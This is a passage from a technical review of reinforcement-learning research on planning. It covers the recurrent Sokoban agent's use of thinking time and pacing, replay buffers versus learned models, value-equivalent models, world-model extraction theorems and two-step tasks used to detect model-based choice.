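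With longer training, DRC agents solved 95% of the medium levels and 80% of the hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues describe DRC(3,3) as a rival to model-based agents such as MuZero on Sokoban. Explicit search could still solve more of the hard levels, but it took longer. A tree search that used the small DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

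### Few levels and extra boxes

Guez and colleagues tested data efficiency by limiting training to 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels. They then measured each agent's generalisation gap, which is the share of training levels it solved minus the share of new levels it solved. A network that had memorised its training levels would have a large gap.

With 10,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5 percentage points for the larger network, DRC(3,3), and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). On a traditional view of learning, the larger network should have the larger gap because it has more room to memorise. Guez and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained both networks to imitate an expert instead of using rewards. The larger network also had the smaller gap in Boxworld, a puzzle about opening locked boxes in the right order.

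An agent trained on only 1,000 levels did worse, even on those levels, than one trained on a larger set. Guez and colleagues think that a varied set acts as a natural curriculum, with easy levels that teach the agent enough to attempt the harder ones. If a small set has few easy levels, the agent may rarely succeed and so have little to learn from.

In the next test, agents trained with four boxes played levels with up to seven on the same board. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and still solved over 90% of the seven-box levels. DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points and fell below 80%. In the earlier experiments, I2A had dropped from 87% with four boxes to 53% with seven, and the standard model-free network from 60% to 23%.

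These results are strong evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence for planning. DRC(3,3) runs nine layers per step and DRC(1,1) runs one, and the extra layers would also help a network that recognised elaborate patterns without looking ahead. The thinking-time test is more specific, because it keeps the weights fixed and changes only how long the network computes.

### More time to think

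In this test, for up to ten steps at the start of a level, Guez and colleagues replaced each action a trained agent chose with one that did nothing. The board stayed the same while the network kept updating its state. These thinking steps raised the DRC networks' success rate on medium levels by about 5%.

A policy stored in a table would gain nothing from such a delay, and neither would the ResNet, which has no memory and always gives the same output for the same image. The flat LSTM has a memory but showed no such improvement. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy that it refines through a series of identical steps, as many planning algorithms do.

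In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a new copy of the DRC to study the effect more closely. It has 1.29 million weights and trained for two billion steps on the ordinary levels. It solved 99.3% of new ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Six thinking steps raised the medium figure to 81.3%.

That rise is the net of gains and losses. The agent solved 6.87% of all levels only with the thinking steps, and 2.23% only without them. Its success rate fell slightly when it thought for more than 16 steps. A textbook search with an accurate model would not usually lose levels by running longer, although Hamrick and colleagues saw MuZero's scores drop when it searched too much with a learned model.

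Thinking time helped largely by letting the agent avoid greedy moves. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it got its first box to a target about four steps too early when it had none. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking time nudged one box to the right, then pushed a second towards its target in a way that blocked a third, and so failed the level. With thinking time, it pushed the second box to its target first and left room for the others. Levels that required more thinking also tended to have longer optimal solutions.

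In other levels, extra thinking time cut out aimless walking, and in a few it led the agent to take a longer route than before. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the agent with A\*, a classical search algorithm that finds shortest solutions. The number of thinking steps the agent needed on a level was only weakly related to the number of positions A\* had to examine, so the levels that are hard for the DRC don't seem to be the same ones that are hard for A\*.

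The benefit of thinking time appeared early in training, mostly within the first 70 million steps. It then grew slightly and held steady on hard levels, but slowly shrank on medium levels even as the agent improved. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent was learning when to take extra thinking time on its own.

They also tested the limits of this ability. The DRC's last layers accept only 10×10 boards, so they replaced them with a simpler readout that works at any size and picks the same move as the original about 78% of the time. Without any further training of the rest of the network, this version solved 64 of 484 human-made levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. One of the larger levels it solved took 128 thinking steps. But on a family of long, simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it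 had. A general search program would solve the larger ones given enough time. The readout may account for part of the failure, but the result suggests that extra time extends the network's computation only up to a point.

### Pacing

In the original game, the DRC has no action for waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, which they call pacing. Pacing achieves nothing on the board, and each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 in their version of the game, so we need to explain why training had not eliminated it.

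Pacing can increase the agent's return if the agent chooses better afterwards. Suppose the agent expects a return of 5 from its current position. Circling for two steps incurs two step penalties and delays all later rewards, which multiplies the later return by 0.97² = 0.94. To break even, the agent has to expect a return of about 5.5 after the circle. Pacing everywhere would therefore be a poor policy, but pacing could help on levels where the agent is about to make a fatal push.

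Several results support this explanation:

- Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, when the agent has had the least time to compute.
- When the agent had six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.
- When the experimenters stepped in at the start of a circle and gave the agent the same number of thinking steps in its place, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
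- Agents that trained with a waiting action, at a lower penalty than moving, replaced many of their circling steps with waiting. The total number of steps spent on both stayed roughly constant.

The waiting experiment is the most persuasive because it shows that training selects for delay itself, whatever form the delay takes. The comparison is imperfect, since these agents' success rates on medium levels varied between 60% and 70%. About a quarter of the early circles also persisted despite the thinking steps, which suggests that some pacing is accidental.

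Taufeeque and colleagues describe the pacing as deliberate. Their evidence supports a weaker reading, that training reinforced pacing because it gives the network more time to compute. This reading doesn't require the network to represent a decision to stall, and a classifier trained on the network's activations could barely detect whether the agent was moving in a circle. The weaker reading is enough for Guez and colleagues' test, which is whether an agent makes good use of extra time, though here the agent also gives up some reward to get that time.

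### The same curve on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues compared the DRC and the ResNet at many points in training. When the two networks did about equally well on easy levels, they tended to do about equally well on harder ones too. If memory let the DRC plan in a way that the ResNet can't, the DRC ought to have done better on the harder levels, which demand more planning.

The DRC and the ResNet did about equally well on medium levels when each solved 95.4% of ordinary ones. The DRC reached that point after 100 million steps and solved 47.9% of medium levels, while the ResNet took a billion steps and solved 50.0%. The gap on medium levels was wider later in training. Both networks reached 97.9% on ordinary levels, the DRC after 500 million steps and the ResNet after two billion, but the DRC then solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%.

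This weakens the case for treating performance on hard puzzles as a sign of a special ability in the recurrent network. The DRC's clearest advantage is that it learns several times faster. Solving hard levels is compatible with two explanations. Both networks may plan, with the ResNet having to plan from scratch at each step, since Taufeeque and colleagues found signs of a plan inside the ResNet too. It is equally possible that both rely on learned patterns, which the DRC can apply repeatedly.

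The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because a ResNet and a DRC differ in many other ways. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, isolated it better. They built pairs of DRC-like agents that used about the same amount of computation per step, but only one agent in each pair carried its state to the next step. They dropped the repeated ticks, so each agent made a single pass through its layers before each move, and they varied the number of layers and the amount of parallel computation in each layer.

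The agents with carried state earned higher returns in every setting and needed fewer layers. At the smallest budget, the best of them had four layers, while the best agent without carried state had eight. At the largest budget, agents without carried state were still improving at 16 layers, while agents with it had levelled off by four. A ConvLSTM has memory components that are wasted when the state does not carry over, which may have favoured the agents with carried state. But when Anokhin and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler network without those components, the agents with carried state again levelled off at fewer layers.

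Anokhin and colleagues also compared a two-layer and a four-layer agent, both with carried state and a large budget. At the start of a level, a simple classifier could read a less complete plan from the two-layer network than from the four-layer one. The two-layer network caught up within a few steps, and the two agents scored almost the same. An agent can thus spread its computation over moves it makes anyway, for example while it walks down a corridor towards a box. They expect this to work only when successive steps belong to the same problem, because earlier computation would not help if each step posed a new puzzle that needed an immediate answer.

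## Whether planning requires a model, and what counts as one

Most older definitions of planning require a model, and the DRC was built without one. It is hard to say whether this counts against the claim that the DRC plans, because the distinction between having a model and lacking one is unclear. Some agents called model-free store experience that works much like a model, and some model-based agents use models that incorrectly predict which states actions lead to.

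### Replayed experience

Dyna-Q's model is little more than a memory of past transitions, and many model-free agents also have one, called a replay buffer. The agent stores each transition it experiences, and between moves it draws old transitions at random and applies its learning update to them again. DQN, a neural network that learns Atari games by Q-learning, originally drew 32 transitions for every four moves.

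Vanseijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, point out that one can see the replay buffer either as the agent's model or as a way to do without one. They prove that a model-based method for evaluating a policy and a model-free method with replay can produce the same sequence of value functions. They also build a general replay method that can imitate one-step learning, a linear version of Dyna, and a range of methods in between.

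van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, extended the comparison to neural networks. A parametric model is one with adjustable weights, such as a network. Suppose such a model matched every transition the agent had seen, and the agent used it only to generate experience from states it had visited. The resulting updates would be indistinguishable from replay. Real learned models have errors, so van Hasselt and colleagues expected that a model used in this way would do no better than the stored data.

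They tested this on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, an agent that updates its policy only with experience from a learned model. SimPLe had 102,400 interactions with each game, about two hours of play. Their own agent was a version of Rainbow DQN, an improved DQN, which they set to replay more often, start replaying sooner, and count rewards over 20 steps instead of three. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It scored higher in 17 of the 26 games and used 3.2 million replayed transitions, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million generated ones.

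This comparison of two agents from 2019 tests only one use of a model. A replay buffer can't easily support look-ahead from the current state, because in a rich environment it will rarely contain that exact state. Even if it does, it records only what followed the action the agent took, not what would have followed the others. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that, in a small maze with four rooms, searching ahead through a learned model helped the agent choose its moves. According to *Organizing Experience* (2018), a model also lets an agent choose which states to update, as prioritised sweeping does. The paper's model-based agent outperformed replay, and the gap grew in larger problems with random outcomes.

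Replacing the buffer with a model can also make learning unstable. An example from van Hasselt and colleagues has two states and no rewards, so both values should be 0. The agent estimates the values as w and 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. If both states are equally likely to come next and the discount factor is 0.99, the average discounted next value is 1.485w. Updating the state valued at w therefore raises the weight, and updating the state valued at 2w lowers it. The weight shrinks to 0 if the agent updates both states equally often, but grows without limit if more than about 68% of the updates start from the state valued at w. Replaying whole episodes evenly avoids this because the starting states and the outcomes come from the same experience, but a learned model can predict next states in proportions that don't match the states the agent updates.

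A buffer also keeps old outcomes, whereas Dyna-Q's model keeps only the latest one. Suppose the agent has left room B by the good exit five times, collecting 10 each time, before the reward drops to 0. The buffer still holds those five transitions, and each new trip adds one with a reward of 0. Replay moves the exit's value towards the average of all the stored outcomes, so the agent needs eight bad trips before it prefers the left door, while Dyna-Q needed one. But if the exit gave a reward of 10 or 0 at random, the buffer would be the better model, because it would hold both outcomes in roughly the right proportions.

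Van Hasselt and colleagues define planning as any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve an agent's predictions or behaviour. They leave models out of the definition, so they avoid the question of whether a buffer is one. By this definition, DQN plans whenever it replays, and the DRC plans when it spends thinking steps on an unchanged board and then solves a level that it would otherwise have failed. But the definition is generous, since it would also cover a network that only recognises patterns better when it runs for longer.

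### Models that are wrong about the world

MuZero's learned model only has to be value equivalent to the game, and does not have to reproduce the board. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. The basic step in evaluating a policy π is to update the value of each state:

new v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)],

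where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same result for every policy and function in the set.

A model can meet this condition and still be wrong about every outcome. Suppose the hall has a third door, which always leads to a room C whose best exit gives a reward of 7. A faulty model predicts that this door leads to room A half the time and to room B the other half. The best exits in A and B give rewards of 4 and 10, which average 7, so the model values the third door at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is correct.

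The error appears when the rewards change. If the best exit in room B drops from 10 to 0, B is worth 2, and the faulty model values the third door at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The correct value is still 6.3. Many models value the door correctly before the change, namely all those that send the agent to A and B equally often and to C the rest of the time. Of these, only the true model is still correct afterward.

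Grimm and colleagues proved this in general. Adding a policy or value function never enlarges the set of value-equivalent models, and with enough of them only the true model is left. With finitely many states and actions, this takes one policy for each action and as many independent value functions as there are states.

A designer may prefer to stop well short of that point. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, on a four-room maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity, because a small model can't represent everything and works better if it represents what is relevant to planning. Zhu makes a similar point about models of the atmosphere, which capture what matters for weather forecasts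 and leave out the rest.

Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero, TreeQN and the value iteration network all learn value-equivalent models, although they acknowledge that this ignores many details. Farquhar and colleagues, however, say that TreeQN can count as model-free.

The condition becomes trivial if the set contains only one value function. For example, a model could be built from the optimal values for the original building, so that every action ends the episode at once with a reward equal to its Q-value, which is 9 for the right door. This model is value equivalent to the real building for that one function, under every policy, but it is just the Q table in another form. When the reward at the good exit drops to 0, the model still gives 9 for the right door. If this counts as a model, every agent that stores Q has one. A more useful measure is how many value functions the model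 handles correctly, from one for the Q table to all of them for the true transition probabilities.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot pursue many different goals without information about where its actions lead. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the full state, receive a goal as an input, and always give the same action for the same history and goal.

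A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either immediately, on the next step or eventually. A longer goal strings these together in order, and a composite goal offers the agent a choice of several sequences. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is:

- The goal depth, n, is the largest number of steps in a sequence that the agent can handle. "Reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2.
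- The failure rate, δ (delta), limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With δ at 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 90% of the best possible probability.

Richens and colleagues showed how to estimate the transition probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals and watching which option it takes. Suppose the right door in the hall is faulty and leads to room B with probability 0.7 and to room A otherwise, and the exits lead back to the hall so the agent can try again. The goal is to use the door ten times and either reach room B at most k times or reach it more than k times. The agent has to commit to an option at the start, because each option requires a different first action. After that, the outcome depends only on the door, so the agent's best choice is the likelier option.

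| k | Chance of at most k arrivals in B | Chance of more than k | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 |

The best agent switches to "at most" when k reaches 7, which matches the door's probability of 7 out of 10. An observer can find this switch from the agent's first actions, without watching it use the door. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse option in each row has less than 90% of the better one's chance of success. With a failure rate of 0.4, the agent could switch at 7 or 8, so the observer would estimate the door's probability as 0.7 or 0.8.

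Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, using the door and arriving in the right place, and the first action adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. For N attempts at a transition with probability P, a standard inequality in statistics puts the switching point within √(N·P(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of N·P. Dividing by N, and replacing N with (n − 1)/2, gives the general bound on the error in the estimate of P:

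error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 451 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

At depth 6, even the good agent's choices reveal little, since the estimate could lie anywhere between 0.17 and 0.83. At depth 51, its choices determine the probability to within 0.11. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent reveals just as much if it can handle goals of depth 451. So even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information to handle long goals.

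The bound is weak for rare events. At depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound for a transition with probability 0.01 is 0.02, so it may be impossible to tell from the agent's choices whether the transition ever happens. If a transition is certain or impossible, the bound is 0. An agent this general in a deterministic world must therefore have exact information about what each action does.

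### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The argument depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also considered an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach with its next action, such as "be in room B on the next step". They proved that its choices place no limits on any transition probability.

Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal. If both doors lead to room B with the same probability, either choice is optimal whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. The agent's policy would be the same in both buildings, so nobody could tell from the policy which building the agent was in.

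### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices and compared them with the true ones. The average errors for some of the settings were:

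| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly well, which suggests that it needs agents to be good only on average. Goals deeper than 50 added little, probably because the remaining error came from the agent, not the method. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, an agent sees each pair about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table.

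The experiment provides less support for claims about model-free agents. Its agents were model-based, since each learned a model from its random steps and used it to make its choices. The extraction method used only those choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but not that model-free training produces one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the theorem's assumptions: that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that it sees the full state.

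For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time whatever the door does. It therefore always has at least half the best possible chance, but its choices don't depend on the door, so an observer can learn nothing about the door from them. When the failure rate is below 0.5, an observer can compare how often the agent picks each option, although the guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the bound rises from 0.11 to about 0.19.

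Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The choice between at most seven and more than seven arrivals out of ten covers 1,024 possible orders of arrival, whereas his goals offer just two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures. With the faulty door, the probability is 0.343 for three arrivals in room B in a row, 0.3 for one arrival in room A, and 0.240 for four arrivals in B in a row. An optimal agent would therefore choose three arrivals in B over one in A, but one in A over four in B. These two choices alone show that the door leads to B with a probability between 0.68 and 0.72.

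More surprisingly, the bound for random agents still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that, once the agent has chosen an option, moving at random is an optimal way to carry it out, because the goals have no time limit and random movement will eventually bring the agent back to the door as often as the goal requires. The agent needs to know the door's probability to choose an option, but it doesn't need to know its own location.

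The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need the transition probabilities. He adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The extension is therefore little help in explaining how an agent such as the forager, which sees only a small part of the arena, finds its way around.

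### Containing a model and consulting it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They use "model-free" to describe what the agent has learned. Their theorem rules out a general agent whose policy carries no information about transitions, but it does not rule out training a general agent on rewards alone. They state explicitly that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its information about transitions to plan.

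A table can satisfy the theorem without using a model. For the faulty door and ten attempts, it needs eleven entries, one for each k from 0 to 10. The entries for 0 to 6 are "more than k" and the rest are "at most k". Anyone who reads all eleven can work out that the door leads to room B about 70% of the time, so the policy contains that information. A robot that uses the table reads one entry and acts on it, without combining the entries or predicting where the door leads.

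The best reply is Ginsberg's point that a table for a truly general agent would be impossibly large. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent of reasonable size therefore has to compute its answers, and a compact way to do so is to store each transition probability once and work out the options from these probabilities. This is a good reason to expect a general agent to use a model, but it is not a proof, because a network might find other shortcuts, and the theorem needs only about n goals for each transition, few enough to fit in a table.

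The theorem also does not cover an agent with a single task, because an observer can't offer it either-or goals. Its ordinary choices provide far less information about the environment. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that gives one action for each state is one of 5²⁰ possibilities, or about 46 bits of information. The transition function can have as many as 400 independent probabilities, so no method could recover them all from that policy with any accuracy. The network behind the policy might contain more information about the environment than the policy does, but finding out would require looking inside the network.

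A Sokoban agent falls somewhere in between. The targets are in different places in each level, which makes the level something like a goal, and the DRC performs well on new levels. But every level requires the same kind of result, and nobody can offer the agent a choice between two sequences of moves. Sokoban also violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether the DRC has a model. Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence of a partial one by examining its weights.

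## Whether behaviour can show that an agent plans

Guez and colleagues judged their Sokoban network by how it played, so a critic can object that something simpler than planning might play the same way. Psychologists have long faced this objection, because they can't look up a rat's policy in a table. They usually answer it with a revaluation test, like the one with the rats that no longer wanted their pellets. The experimenter changes something after training, lets the animal find out about the change in one place, and then watches what it does in another, before it can learn the new answer by trial and error.

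*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces the logic of these tests to Tolman's maze experiments with rats, which it sorts into two kinds. In latent learning, which changes a reward, the animal explores a maze, learns that there is now a reward at one spot, and is tested on whether it immediately takes the shortest path there. In a detour experiment, which changes a transition, a barrier appears on a familiar route. An agent can pass one test and fail the other.

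### Changing a reward, then a transition

Suppose each exit in the building opens onto its own yard, where the agent collects its reward on arrival. The yards outside room A hold rewards of 4 and 1, and those outside room B hold rewards of 10 and 2. As before, the trained agent values the left door at 3.6 and the right door at 9.

The experimenter changes the rewards by swapping the 4 and the 10. She puts the agent in each room a few times and lets it use the better exit, so that it discovers the swap without standing in the hall. She then puts it in the hall and records its first choice. It should now go left, which is worth 9, compared with 3.6 for going right.

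To change a transition, she starts again from the original building and leaves every reward in its yard, but reroutes the two better exits. The one in room A now leads to the yard with 10, and the one in room B leads to the yard with 4. The rest of the procedure and the correct answer are the same.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a study that ran this pair of tests on people. Participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, and had to choose between the two opening pictures.

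An agent with stored Q-values fails both tests, because it can't correct its values for the doors until it has used the doors again. An agent that searches ahead through an updated model finds the reward of 10 beyond room A and passes both.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a method that falls between these two, the successor representation. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to arrive in every other state if it keeps to its present policy, with later arrivals discounted:

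M(s, s′) = E[1(s₁ = s′) + γ·1(s₂ = s′) + γ²·1(s₃ = s′) + …].

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s, E is the average over what might happen, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Many papers also count the starting state, but rewards in the building come on arrival, so the count begins with the next one. If R(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, then

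V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′).

*Reward Bases* derives this kind of formula by grouping the rewards in the return by place instead of by time step. The formula multiplies each place's reward by the discounted number of visits the agent expects to make there, then adds up the results.

To choose between doors, the agent needs one row of M for each. Under the trained policy, the row for the right door has 0.9 for the yard that held 10 and 0 for the other yards. The row for the left door has 0.9 for the yard that held 4. When the rewards swap, the agent learns the new R for each yard and multiplies again, which gives 9 for left and 3.6 for right, so it goes left on its first attempt.

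When the exits change instead, every R stays the same. The agent has updated its rows for the two rooms, but not its rows for the doors, which are stored totals, because it has not used the doors since the change. It still calculates 9 for the right door, so it goes right.

| Agent | Reward change: left / right | Transition change: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 9 / 3.6 | 9 / 3.6 |
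| Stored Q-values | 3.6 / 9 | 3.6 / 9 |
| Successor representation | 9 / 3.6 | 3.6 / 9 |
| Search with an updated model | 9 / 3.6 | 9 / 3.6 |

Even when only rewards change, the successor representation can give wrong values, because it predicts the states that the old policy would visit. Suppose the reward in the poorer yard outside room A rises from 1 to 20. The old policy never went there, so the row for the left door has a 0 for that yard, and the agent still values the door at 3.6, whereas a search would give 18. People seem to share some of this weakness. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which human participants had trouble with changes to transitions and to the policy.

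Passing both tests is good evidence that an agent has used separate knowledge of rewards and transitions, but weaker evidence about when it did so. A Dyna agent chooses by stored values, but it will also go left in both tests if it has time to replay transitions between the change and the choice. To distinguish it from an agent that searches in the hall, the experimenter would have to leave it no time to replay.

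### The two-step task

A revaluation test yields one informative choice for each change, after which the subject starts to learn from experience. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task with something like a small revaluation in every trial.

Seventeen people did 201 trials each. Each trial began with a choice between two options, marked with Tibetan characters that had no meaning in the task. Each option led to its own second stage 70% of the time (the common transition) and to the other option's second stage 30% of the time (the rare transition). At the second stage, the participant chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so participants always had something new to learn.

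The building can play the same role if its doors are unreliable. Suppose the right door leads to room B 70% of the time and to room A otherwise, while the left door leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B otherwise. An agent that currently values both rooms at 0.5 goes right, lands in room A by a rare transition, and gets a reward of 1 there.

A model-free learner that credits the door with the final reward will raise its value for the right door, say to 0.75, and leave the left door at 0.5. It repeats its choice. A model-based learner raises its value for room A to 0.75 and works out what each door is now worth:

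- left: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675
- right: 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.575

It switches to the left door, because that is the usual way to the room where it found the reward. After a trial with no reward, the same reasoning runs in the opposite direction:

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats | repeats |
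| Rare transition, reward | repeats | switches |
| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats |

Real choices are noisy, so researchers look at how often a participant repeats the first choice after each kind of trial.

The participants showed both patterns. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which model-free learning of this kind can't explain. The reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 participants, and the dependence on transitions was positive in 10. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to the choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, an area that researchers had linked to model-free learning,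 reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's choices.

### A network that shows the model-based pattern

The task became a standard way to look for planning. In a *Nature Neuroscience* paper on the prefrontal cortex, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free method to train an artificial recurrent network on a version with one reward probability for each second-stage state. At every step the network received its current observation and its previous action and reward. After training, they froze the weights and let the network play new episodes.

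The network's choices showed the model-based pattern, in which the agent switches after a rare transition leads to a reward. Because the weights were fixed, the training algorithm played no part in how the network adjusted from trial to trial. The network adjusted through its activity, which carried information between trials. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's reward prediction errors, the gaps between expected and actual reward, with those of the two textbook strategies. The model-based strategy's errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors, and the model-free strategy's for almost none. They suggest that model-based learning in the brain's prefrontal cortex might arise in the same way, from model-free training driven by dopamine.

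Behaviour that looks model-based may not show that model-free training has produced a planner. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, was more careful on this point. In its task, the common transition had a probability of 0.75, and one second stage gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Only the identity of the better stage changed between episodes. The trained network showed what the paper calls a perfectly model-based profile. But the paper adds that a model-free system with the right description of the state could produce the same pattern, and says of this possibility, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

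### Habits that look like planning

The suspicion came from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which simulated several agents on the task. In the original version, an optimised model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, so planning brought no benefit. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found the same in its own simulations. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version with clearer differences, in which the common transition has a probability of 0.8 and there is no second choice. One room pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based agent won 64.9% of the time and the simple model-free agent 59.4%.

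The clearer differences also made the test easier to fool. Akam and colleagues describe an agent that uses the last reward as a cue. It treats what happened on the previous trial as part of its present state, and needs only four rules:

- reward in room A: go left
- reward in room B: go right
- no reward in room A: go right
- no reward in room B: go left

These rules match the model-based learner in every row of the table of predictions. For example, if the agent went right, landed in room A by a rare transition and got a reward, it now goes left. The agent never predicts where a door leads. It can learn the four rules by ordinary model-free methods, because they bring more reward over many trials. Once it has learned them, the habit is fixed and needs no further updating.

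A second mimic is harder to distinguish from a planner. It assumes that one room is good and the other bad, and keeps updating its estimate of which is the good one. If it starts undecided and finds a reward in room A, it raises its probability that A is the good room to 0.8. It lowers this to about 0.79 to allow for the chance that the rooms have just swapped, and another reward in A raises it to about 0.94. It goes left whenever A seems better and right whenever B does. Akam and colleagues call this the latent-state strategy, after the hidden fact that it tracks. It earned about as much as the model-based agent.

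Akam and colleagues call this agent's estimate a form of world model that lets it approximate the results of planning. But the agent does not predict the state that would follow from each action. "If A is good, go left" is a stored response, and the agent would keep following it even if someone swapped the doors.

Even the simplest model-free agent, which ignored transitions, showed a model-based pattern under the standard analysis of the modified task. When an agent strongly prefers one door, it is usually the better one. Choosing the better door more often leads to a reward after a common transition or no reward after a rare one, so these results tend to follow choices that the agent was already likely to repeat.

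Akam and colleagues suggest several remedies, which deal with different parts of the problem:

- Adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice was the better one removed the false pattern from the simple model-free agent. It does nothing about the two mimics.
- Looking several trials back exposes the four-rule agent, because only the last trial affects its choice. The latent-state agent passes, since its estimate fades gradually, much as a model-based agent's values do.
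- Fitting each strategy to the data and comparing the fits did separate the latent-state agent from the model-based one. But this was with ten sessions of 10,000 trials per agent, and the differences were small. Real data sets are usually much smaller, and real subjects may mix strategies.
- Keeping training short gives subjects less chance to discover the regularity. The people in the original experiments did only about 200 trials, and knew the structure of the task beforehand, so Akam and colleagues think the mimics an unlikely explanation for most of the human results.
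- Recordings from the brain may distinguish strategies that behaviour can't.
- Reversing the transitions from time to time breaks the fixed link between where a reward turns up and which action is best.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used the last remedy, in a task where common transitions occasionally became rare and rare ones common. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) also used changing transitions, but gave its artificial agent an input that indicated which setting was in force. An agent with that input could manage with eight rules instead of four, using four for each setting, so changing the transitions no longer rules out a habit.

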